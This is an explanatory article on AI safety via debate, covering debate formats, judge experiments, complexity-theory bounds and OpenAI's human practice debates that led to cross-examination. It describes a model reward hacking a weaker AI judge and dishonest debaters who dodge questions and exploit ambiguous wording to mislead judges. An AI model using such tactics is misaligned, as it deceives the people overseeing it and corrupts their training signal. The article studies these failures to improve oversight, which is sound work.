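# Why one round of AI debate may not be enough for a judge, and what rebuttal and cross-examination add

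## How debate is meant to help a judge, and what counts as one round

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people in charge of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks a winner. Developers can then use the verdict as a training signal. It is still unclear how much arguing the judge needs. Each debater could make one argument and stop, or the debaters could also reply to each other, question each other, or take questions from the judge. The evidence for each addition is different.

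Debate is meant to solve a problem with how developers train language models. They reward answers that a human or AI judge rates highly, so a judge who cannot check an answer ends up rewarding whatever looks right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Google DeepMind. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on an AI judge's verdicts. The team rewarded a model for mathematics solutions that a weaker model accepted. After an early peak, the share of correct final answers fell while the reward kept climbing. In this failure, called reward hacking, the model learns the judge's mistakes instead of the task. The team could detect the decline because mathematics has answer keys. Most of the work that people want from AI has none, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an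 expert would struggle to judge an autonomous agent's full output directly.

### The debate game

The simplest version of the game in Irving and colleagues has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

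In training, the last step is to turn the judge's votes into a reward for each debater. Kenton and colleagues ask their AI judge for eight separate votes. If six go to the first debater, that debater receives a reward of 0.75 and its opponent receives 0.25.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which swings the judge back to Alaska. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement brings up something the judge had forgotten or never knew, and the judge may feel sure at every stage and still be wrong. The game therefore ends when one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels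 ready to decide.

The exchange stays short because it follows a single line of argument instead of listing the beaches, temperatures and air fares. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, since Bali was enough to defeat her first answer. In theory, a limited judge can settle harder questions when the debaters take more turns responding to each other.

All of this depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who expects an equally able opponent does best by telling the truth, because the opponent will expose any false statement. Irving and colleagues say that the claim is empirical. It could hold for some kinds of questions or some judges and fail for others.

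"AI safety via debate" first tested the idea without language. Two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but on only 74.4% if the liar could wait and adapt. Much of the honest player's advantage evidently came from making the liar commit. The test also favored honesty because the players could reveal only true pixels, whereas debaters using language can make false statements.

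More recent evidence suggests that whether the claim holds depends heavily on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a strong model debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

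### One question in five formats

Suppose Maria, the judge, wants to know whether she can get home by bus after a concert that ends at 23:15. Only the debaters have the timetable and a map. The right answer is no, because the last bus leaves at 23:40 from the railway station, which is thirty minutes' walk from the concert hall.

With *two independent arguments*, neither debater sees what the other writes. The dishonest debater writes that the concert ends at 23:15 and the last bus leaves at 23:40, which gives Maria twenty-five minutes to spare. The honest debater writes that buses stop serving the hall at 22:00. Both sets of facts are true, but Maria has to work out by herself how they fit together. Neither debater mentions where the 23:40 bus leaves from, which would settle the question.

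In *answer and critique*, an honest critic reads the dishonest argument before writing, so they can address the step that fails by pointing out that the 23:40 leaves from the station and Maria wouldn't get there until 23:45. If the dishonest debater writes the critique instead, Maria reads a correct answer followed by a misleading attack, and nobody replies to it.

*Answer, critique and rebuttal* gives the first speaker another turn. If the honest debater spoke first, they could use the rebuttal to defend a correct answer against a bad objection. In this example, the dishonest debater spoke first and uses the rebuttal to claim falsely that a footbridge cuts the walk to fifteen minutes. Maria cannot know that the footbridge doesn't exist, and the honest debater has no turn left to tell her. An extra turn helps whichever debater can make better use of the last word, which may be the dishonest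 one.

*Cross-examination* lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. Suppose the copy dates from just after the opening argument, and the honest debater asks it which stop the 23:40 leaves from. The copy has not seen the critique, so it cannot tailor its answer to avoid it. If it names the station, the honest debater shows Maria the reply, and she can decide based on the long walk. If it names the hall, the dishonest side is committed to a plain falsehood about the timetable. The idea came from practice debates at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters kept shifting what their words meant.

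In *judge questioning*, Maria asks about the bus stop herself. A debater who has read the whole exchange then answers, knowing how the answer could affect her decision. Maria also has to think of the question, and if it never occurs to her that the bus might leave from somewhere else, being allowed to ask helps her little.

Experiments with judge questioning tend to combine it with other features. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tests interactive debate, in which the judge can make a statement after each round, such as a question or a request to examine a sub-problem. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges comment, tell the debaters how probable each answer now looks, and choose whether to accept a small penalty for another round. Seeing those probabilities helps a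 debater decide what to argue next, even if the judge asks nothing.

### What "single-turn" means

A turn is one statement by one debater, and a round is one turn by each. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of round. In simultaneous debate, both debaters see only the statements from earlier rounds, while in sequential debate the second speaker also sees what the first has just said. A single round therefore contains a reply only if the debate is sequential.

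The literature is inconsistent about what counts as a round. Irving and colleagues call the exchange of "Alaska" and "Bali" a two-round debate, and a page later use "a single round" for an entire game. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the judge reads two arguments whose writers never saw each other's work. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), adds a second turn in which writers attack the opposing argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a format called double consultancy, which has two speeches for each answer but no reply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal,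 2026) includes an "openings-only" debate in which, unlike in the first Parrish study, the critic reads the proposed answer before speaking.

| Study | Name of the format | What the judge reads | Does either side answer the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | Single-turn debate | One argument for each answer | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | Two-turn debate | The same, plus a counter to each argument | Yes, in the second turn |
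| Arnesen and colleagues | Double consultancy | Two speeches for each answer | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debate | Two speeches for each answer | Yes, in the second speech |
| Elasky and colleagues | Openings-only debate | An answer and a critic's view of it | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Debate-AB | A solution and a critique | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Debate-ABA | A solution, a critique and a rebuttal | Yes, twice |

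The labels matter for interpreting results. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in how well the judge did. Both versions included the critique, so the experiment compares one reply with several and doesn't show whether the judge would do as well with one argument from each side and no reply. After their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed to help because they were independent of each other, and that debate might need statements that point out the other side's deficiencies.

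Double consultancy comes closer to isolating the effect of the reply, because the judge reads the same number of speeches as in a debate but the speakers don't see each other's. The comparison is still imperfect because Arnesen and colleagues trained one model to win debates and another to persuade a judge with no opponent present, so the speakers differ as well as the format.

### What researchers compare debate with

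The most common baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser defends one answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. They designed it as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which annotators who cannot tell true from false teach a model to sound truthful. To keep the comparison fair, they doubled the adviser's length limit so that a round of consultancy can hold as much argument as a round of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

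Consultancy is probably too easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study, because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy. They therefore also report "open" consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In both that study and the one by Carro and colleagues, the judge questions the consultant but not the debaters, so the two conditions differ in whether the judge asks questions as well as in whether there is an opponent.

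Direct answering, in which the judge answers with no help from debaters, is the harder test. Carro and colleagues make a similar comparison by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. When the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, direct answering has two versions, without the text and with it. The AI judge in Khan and colleagues scored 48% without the text and 92.5% with it, and the gap shows how much room debaters had to help.

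Debate research relies heavily on this hidden-passage setting. Ideally, the debaters would reason better than the judge, but such debaters were hard to find in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who merely know more. Most of the later experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built for another purpose. It contains 6,737 four-option questions about English texts, many of them science fiction stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). About half of the questions form a hard subset. Most readers who had only 45 seconds to answer one of these questions got it wrong, but each has a clear answer for people who read the whole text. On the hard questions, a majority vote of three unhurried readers was right 89.1% of the time.

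For debate, researchers usually cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. In one question from Arnesen and colleagues, the judge must decide whether a family is travelling together as missionaries who want to colonise new planets or to make money. Both debaters can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that are genuine. Michael and colleagues showed judges only the quoted parts of the story, while Parrish and colleagues gave judges in the single-turn study 90 seconds with the full passage.

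The effect of extra rounds is hard to interpret when the judge can't see the passage. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debaters can reveal up to 1.8% of an average story each round, so a judge who does better after four rounds than after one has read more of the story as well as more replies. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakened in the earlier experiments once judges could see the passage, and infer that some of the gain probably came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from judges checking arguments better.

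### Debate without a judge

Multi-agent debate is a separate line of research in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then take a majority vote. There is no judge, and no model gains by defeating another.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that voting accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, a single copy of a small Qwen model averaged 72.1%. Five copies that voted without discussion averaged 76.9%, while five that discussed before voting averaged 73.8% in the best of the discussion formats. The paper's proof assumes that each model counts its peers' answers and updates its beliefs accordingly. Under that assumption, a model's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round.

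This doesn't prove that extra rounds are useless to a judge, because the models in the proof respond only to how many peers chose each answer, not to reasons. Maria, by contrast, changes her mind because somebody tells her that the bus leaves from the station.

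## What extra turns can settle in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues use it to work out what each extra turn could add to a debate. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. H has to be fast. Its running time must be *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice argues for yes, Bob argues for no, and both play perfectly.

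### From no debate to many turns

In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x such that", and ∀y means "for every statement y".

| Turns | When the verdict is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | ΣₙP, the nth level |
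| Polynomially many | The same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

With no debaters, the judge can settle only the problems in P, which are those a fast algorithm can solve, such as checking whether a number is prime.

With one turn, Alice can give the judge a solution to check, and the problems that can be settled this way form the class NP. A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in seconds. Alice wins by showing a solution if the puzzle has one, but nothing she writes will pass the check if it doesn't.

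The second turn lets Bob reply, so Alice needs a statement that holds up against every reply he could make. Suppose the judge in the holiday debate between Alaska and Bali could reliably tell which of any two destinations is better. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so her only winning move is to name the best destination. The judge only has to compare two destinations, because Bob has already searched the rest for a better one.

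Each further turn adds one more "there is" or "for every". A mate-in-two chess puzzle has the three-turn form: there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White that gives checkmate.

In the last row, the number of turns can grow with the length of the question. The debaters can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps as long as a description of its state stays small.

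Nobody has proved that these classes differ. If P equaled NP, every row with a fixed number of turns would collapse into P, and a fast judge could in principle manage without the debaters. The question was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%, up one percentage point after Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of a related algebraic conjecture.

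### Two arguments written blind

Neither statement in a single-turn debate can depend on the other, so the debate doesn't belong in the second row, even though it also gives the judge two statements.

Suppose the right answer is no. In the statement-and-reply game, Bob wins if he can point out a flaw in any argument Alice could make, and he can choose a different reply for each (∀x ∃y: H = 0). If he writes without seeing her argument, he must meet a much stronger requirement, because he needs one statement that defeats everything she might have written (∃y ∀x: H = 0).

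Suppose the dishonest debater in the debate about Maria's bus can lie about either the time of the last bus or the stop it leaves from, and the honest debater has room to correct only one of these. If the honest debater has read their opponent's argument, they correct whichever lie is in it. Otherwise they have to guess, and may use their whole argument to correct a lie their opponent didn't tell.

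Russell and Sundaram (1998), in *Symmetric alternation captures BPP*, studied the class that matches this format, called S₂P. Fortnow (2002), in *Complexity Class of the Week*, describes it as a courtroom in which two lawyers submit written arguments and neither sees the other's. One can picture a grid with a row for each argument the "yes" lawyer could submit and a column for each argument the "no" lawyer could submit. Each cell holds a 1 if "yes" would win and a 0 if "no" would. A problem is in S₂P if some fast judge produces a row of all 1s whenever the answer is yes and a column of all 0s whenever it is no. Maria's grid has neither:

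| | Honest debater corrects the time | Honest debater corrects the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater lies about the time | 0 | 1 |
| Dishonest debater lies about the stop | 1 | 0 |

The loss is probably large. S₂P contains NP, along with the problems where a "no" answer has a proof that the judge can check quickly. Fortnow (2026) writes in a second *Complexity Class of the Week* that, under standard assumptions, S₂P goes only a little further, to the problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could get answers to NP questions along the way. Researchers generally expect the second level of the hierarchy, which a statement and a reply can reach, to be larger.

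Choosing arguments at random doesn't get around this. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that when both players move at once and may randomise, estimating the game's value to within a fixed margin is essentially as hard as the hardest problems in S₂P, and no harder.

More blind rounds should help, though, if the debaters can read the earlier ones. Irving and colleagues suggest this format to remove any advantage from speaking first or second, but it may make the game noisier or harder to learn. Russell and Sundaram note that their class generates its own hierarchy, which corresponds to the polynomial hierarchy. The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues stopped after one blind round, so it tested a format that is weak even in theory.

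### Why many turns reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues give a short proof that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

1. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE has a fast H and a polynomial number of turns n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁: H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.
2. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀.
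3. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening that keeps her winning whatever Bob says, then another such statement after his reply, and so on until H outputs 1.
4. If the formula is false, Bob has a reply to every opening that keeps him winning, and H ends up outputting 0.

The debaters in this game cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out the winner by running through every possible debate one at a time and reusing the same memory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the theoretical limit with cross-examination as NEXP, which researchers believe is larger than PSPACE.

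The proof relies mostly on the textbook result, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why that result holds. A computation that uses little memory can still run for exponentially many steps, far too many for a judge to follow. So Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the computation contains an error. They repeat this on the half he picks until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each challenge halves the part in dispute, so n challenges are enough for 2ⁿ steps.

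### Sixteen numbers and four challenges

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many fall in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
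| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the count above it, and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had put the extra prime in 1–8 by claiming five primes there, Bob would have challenged that half instead. Two counts that add up to a false total cannot both be true, so Bob always has a false half to choose. If Alice had said six and divided it correctly, every challenge would have led to a true claim and she would have won.

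Four challenges are enough for 16 numbers because 16 is 2⁴. Thirty are enough for 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion, and the judge still tests only one of them. To count the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run. A debate would need only 200 challenges.

The thirty challenges work because each one responds to what Alice has just said. If Bob had to choose all thirty halves before seeing her divisions, she could hide the false prime at random and he would have about one chance in a billion of reaching it.

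### One path through the tree

The possible debates on a question form a tree that branches wherever a debater could have said something else. With six turns and ten possible statements at each, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads only one. That debate is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater has picked the strongest line of argument available, so the ones they passed over should have done no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can watch two professionals play one game and reasonably guess that the winner is the stronger player.

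For this to work, refuting one of the opponent's points has to be enough to win. Otherwise both sides would have to answer everything and the debate would branch again. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worry that people may find their rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may go on believing the moving one. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are even harder to handle under this rule. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence.

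A path can also stop too soon. In the holiday debate, the verdict is Bali after two turns, Alaska after three and Bali again after four, so stopping after three turns would give a worse answer than stopping after two. The two-turn verdict is right only by luck, since nobody has mentioned the passport yet. An extra turn is sure to help only if it brings the debate to a claim that the judge can assess and the other side cannot undermine.

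Irving and colleagues propose checking whether a debate has reached that point by asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. If the last few statements still reverse the verdict, the debate is not working.

Some questions will need more turns than any practical limit allows. Finding the average of a million measurements by repeated halving, for example, takes about twenty challenges. When the limit is too short, an honest debater should be able to say so and win. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 moves about who wins a long game. Alice says that 100 moves cannot settle the question and then plays to delay her defeat, while Bob tries to beat her before the moves run out. If he fails, she has shown her admission of ignorance was justified. The judge must reward such admissions only when a debater can defend them, or both sides would plead ignorance about everything.

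### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob must always know which half of Alice's claim is false, which in the prime debate means knowing the true count for every range. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that the 2018 protocol can fail when the debaters have equal but limited computing power, because Alice may be able to make a false argument that Bob cannot efficiently refute.

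The theoretical result also depends on perfect play, which training may not produce. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They hope that debaters who play nearly perfectly would still be trying to be honest, but say this hope is far from a solid argument.

Finally, the judge must be right about the last small claim. A judge who thinks 15 is prime will accept a count of seven primes, however well Bob has argued. Irving and colleagues give the harder example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the words mean. But Irving and colleagues expect this to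 leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

Small errors by the judge matter most when a conclusion depends on every piece of evidence. "How to Have a Sensitive Debate" gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. A mistake about one paper reverses the answer if Alice says that 50 of them support the claim, but not if she says that two thirds do.

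The halving method works for a simulation in which each state determines the next, but randomness causes trouble. If every step includes some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no single false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

### How much the judge has to read

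A debate with polynomially many turns could still be far too long for a person to read, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how much of the transcript the judge has to look at. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, across the question and transcript, and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The debaters can write as much as they like, and the judge can use each bit to decide which one to read next.

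Suppose a computer could answer the question with a circuit of about a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the gate's output and its two inputs, so 23 bits are enough to check a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Bob's move cross-examination, although he is marking an error in a written calculation, not questioning an earlier copy of Alice.

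Harder problems need one more stage. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate with many turns. Alice then writes out the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a wrong step, so the judge no longer has to read the debate itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debaters can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly this way when the amount the judge reads grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus some fixed advice for each length of question.

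They conclude that a question one million bits long needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because by their own formula the number of queries depends on the number of gates in the judge's calculation. The judge would read 23 bits for a million gates, but 43 if the number of gates were the square of the question's length. Both numbers are tiny next to a million, and the judge cannot do much better. If the answer can depend on any bit of the question, even a judge who chooses bits at random and tolerates some errors must read about 17.

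These results concern how much the judge reads and don't limit the number of turns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate with many short turns, in which the two sides take turns moving down the circuit, each pointing to the input that supports their case. The judge reads every move, which is about 1,001 bits for a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 layers, compared with 23 when Alice writes everything down and Bob replies once. More turns can therefore mean more reading for the judge. The reply is essential in the 23-bit version because Bob has to see Alice's calculation before he can point to a mistake in it.

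A bit is also an odd unit for a human judge, who weighs whole claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) count human judgements instead, and give a protocol that needs only a fixed number of them however long the computation runs. The 2026 method is also difficult to use when the judge is a person or a language model, because Alice must know the judge's calculation to write it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as little checking as the theory predicts.

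## The practice debates that led to cross-examination

In the complexity proofs, Alice and Bob never miss a flaw, and the judge never loses track of the argument. In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving tried debate at OpenAI with people in all three roles. Their debates had many turns from the start, but judges still couldn't reliably tell who was right. *Writeup*, published in early 2020, describes what went wrong and the rules the team added in response, the last of which was cross-examination.

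### Physics puzzles and human debaters

Language models in 2019 were too weak to hold a debate worth judging. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) therefore proposed having people play the AI debaters, so that researchers could study judges without waiting for better models. It describes an informal debate about whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

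The OpenAI team compared training an AI system to paying a physicist according to how good the physicist's answers look to a layperson. Rules that make honest physicists win in front of a lay judge might also make honest AI systems win, even when the systems know more than their supervisors.

The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.

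Finding good questions took some work. In one about slinkies, videos clearly show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions looked fine until somebody had to write the dishonest argument and found that the question was vague enough to make it reasonable.

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI also tried debates about a passage the judge couldn't see, but they preferred physics questions, partly because these force the judge to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. Such concepts gave the team the most trouble. Later experiments with stories mostly leave out this difficulty, because a judge can understand the words in a story even without seeing the text.

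The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. When debates missed this target, the team tried to find an example that showed the problem clearly, changed the rules to address it and ran more debates. If they found rules that worked reliably, they planned to test them with harder questions and more devious debaters.

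### What went wrong with free text

The first debates had almost no rules. Debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The two intended baselines were how often judges were right before reading anything and how often they were right after reading a single explanation, which could be correct or incorrect. The second is close to what later researchers call consultancy, but without questions from the judge.

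They gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed. But even very smart and motivated people, who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, didn't judge reliably. The debaters could also reply to each other, so neither replies nor contact with the judge was enough by itself to ensure that the honest debater won.

A dishonest debater could avoid discussing the weak part of their argument, even though in theory the rest of the debate should focus on it once the honest debater finds it. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and then asked why two icebergs with different densities should give the same result. The honest debater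 now had two questions to answer, and their original question was still unanswered.

A judge reading a long exchange has trouble remembering which objections each side has dealt with. Both debaters also tended to repeat slightly different versions of their most compelling point. In a 2021 podcast with Filan, Barnes doubted that closer reading would have been enough. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't tell which alleged mistake to look into.

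The dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down in a way that led to the wrong answer, even if every statement in the argument was true. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this argument than when they built their own and the dishonest debater attacked it, so it mattered who set out a case first. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had a related worry, because competitive policy debate is known to treat attack and defence unequally.

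### Structured rounds and recursion

The team responded by giving both debaters the same jobs at the same time. What they call a round contains several turns by each debater:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims, and these must fit into 250 characters together with the statement they support.
2. Both read the opposing argument and write objections, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
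3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the whole subject of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a set number of rounds. The judge then decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. The judge can look at earlier rounds, mainly to understand the words used in the last one.

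In each round, the debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, so each can present the problem in their own way. They write their objections after reading the other side's argument, so they can attack what it says, which they can't do in single-turn debate. Recursion then deals with the dodging, because if a debater challenges an objection and it is chosen for the next round, the debate depends on that objection and the debater can't return to a stronger part of the case.

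Somebody still has to choose which objection comes next. At first, the team let the dishonest debater choose, because a format that worked under those conditions ought to work under easier ones. A later version picked one of the two debaters at random to choose. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* explains that the dishonest debater could then raise the same question every time they had control, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand.

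The solution was to deduct points for each choice. If each choice loses a debater one point and winning earns ten, an honest debater who needs three choices to reach the flaw gains seven points overall. A dishonest debater can make as many choices as they like, but if the honest argument has no flaw, they will never win the points back. The penalty lets the judge benefit from the debaters' knowledge of where the real mistake is.

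At first, recursion also didn't address arguments that are misleading as a whole. If every claim in such an argument is true, an honest debater who has to attack one of them will lose. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question for the next round and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion.

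The judge is also instructed to assume that one debater is completely honest, so any claim both accept must be true, and a debater caught lying should lose. Looking for one lie is often easier than weighing two whole arguments. However, Michael and colleagues later pointed out that a judge can't always determine whether a debater has lied.

Concessions are harder to interpret. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded, though they said they were fairly sure this was wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if they concede a bad objection, and an 80% chance of defeating it if they challenge it. They should concede, and the judge would then wrongly assume that the objection would probably have succeeded.

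### One phrase, two meanings

Recursion made the debates easier to follow but left the judge to rule on a very short claim with little context. Most short claims have more than one meaning, so the dishonest debater could use one meaning when defending the claim itself and another when defending what followed from it.

In its simplest form, the dishonest debater's argument claims first that X is true and then that X implies Y. X is ambiguous: under one reading it is true but doesn't imply Y, and under the other it would imply Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges the first step, the dishonest debater adopts the first reading, and if the honest debater challenges the second step, the dishonest debater adopts the second. Barnes agreed with Filan that this is very similar to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

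One dishonest argument in the physics debates was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. But "the iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it.

For example, suppose the iceberg weighs 900 grams, so it pushes aside 900 millilitres of water. At first, ice takes up 800 millilitres of that space and the air bubble takes up 100. Once water replaces the air, the iceberg sinks until 900 millilitres of ice are below the surface.

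| What "the iceberg" means | Volume below the surface before | Volume below the surface after | Is "its displacement increases" true? | Would it make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 800 ml | 900 ml | Yes | No |
| The ice and the air | 900 ml | 900 ml | No | Yes, if it were true |

The water level depends on the total, which stays at 900. The dishonest argument works only if the reader takes the first meaning in one step and the second in the next.

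An honest debater can explain this, but the example explanation that Barnes and colleagues give takes up more than 220 of the 250 characters. The judge also has to compare two rounds to see the point. The team found that the explanation might sometimes work but wasn't reliable, even though this was an easy case because most judges can understand volume.

The same phrase had other meanings. "Displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the space the ice takes up or the water its weight pushes aside, and a debater might even bring in the air it displaces. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the downward force, which differ slightly because air also buoys the iceberg up. A judge can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because the character limit is so tight that the honest debater will be ambiguous too.

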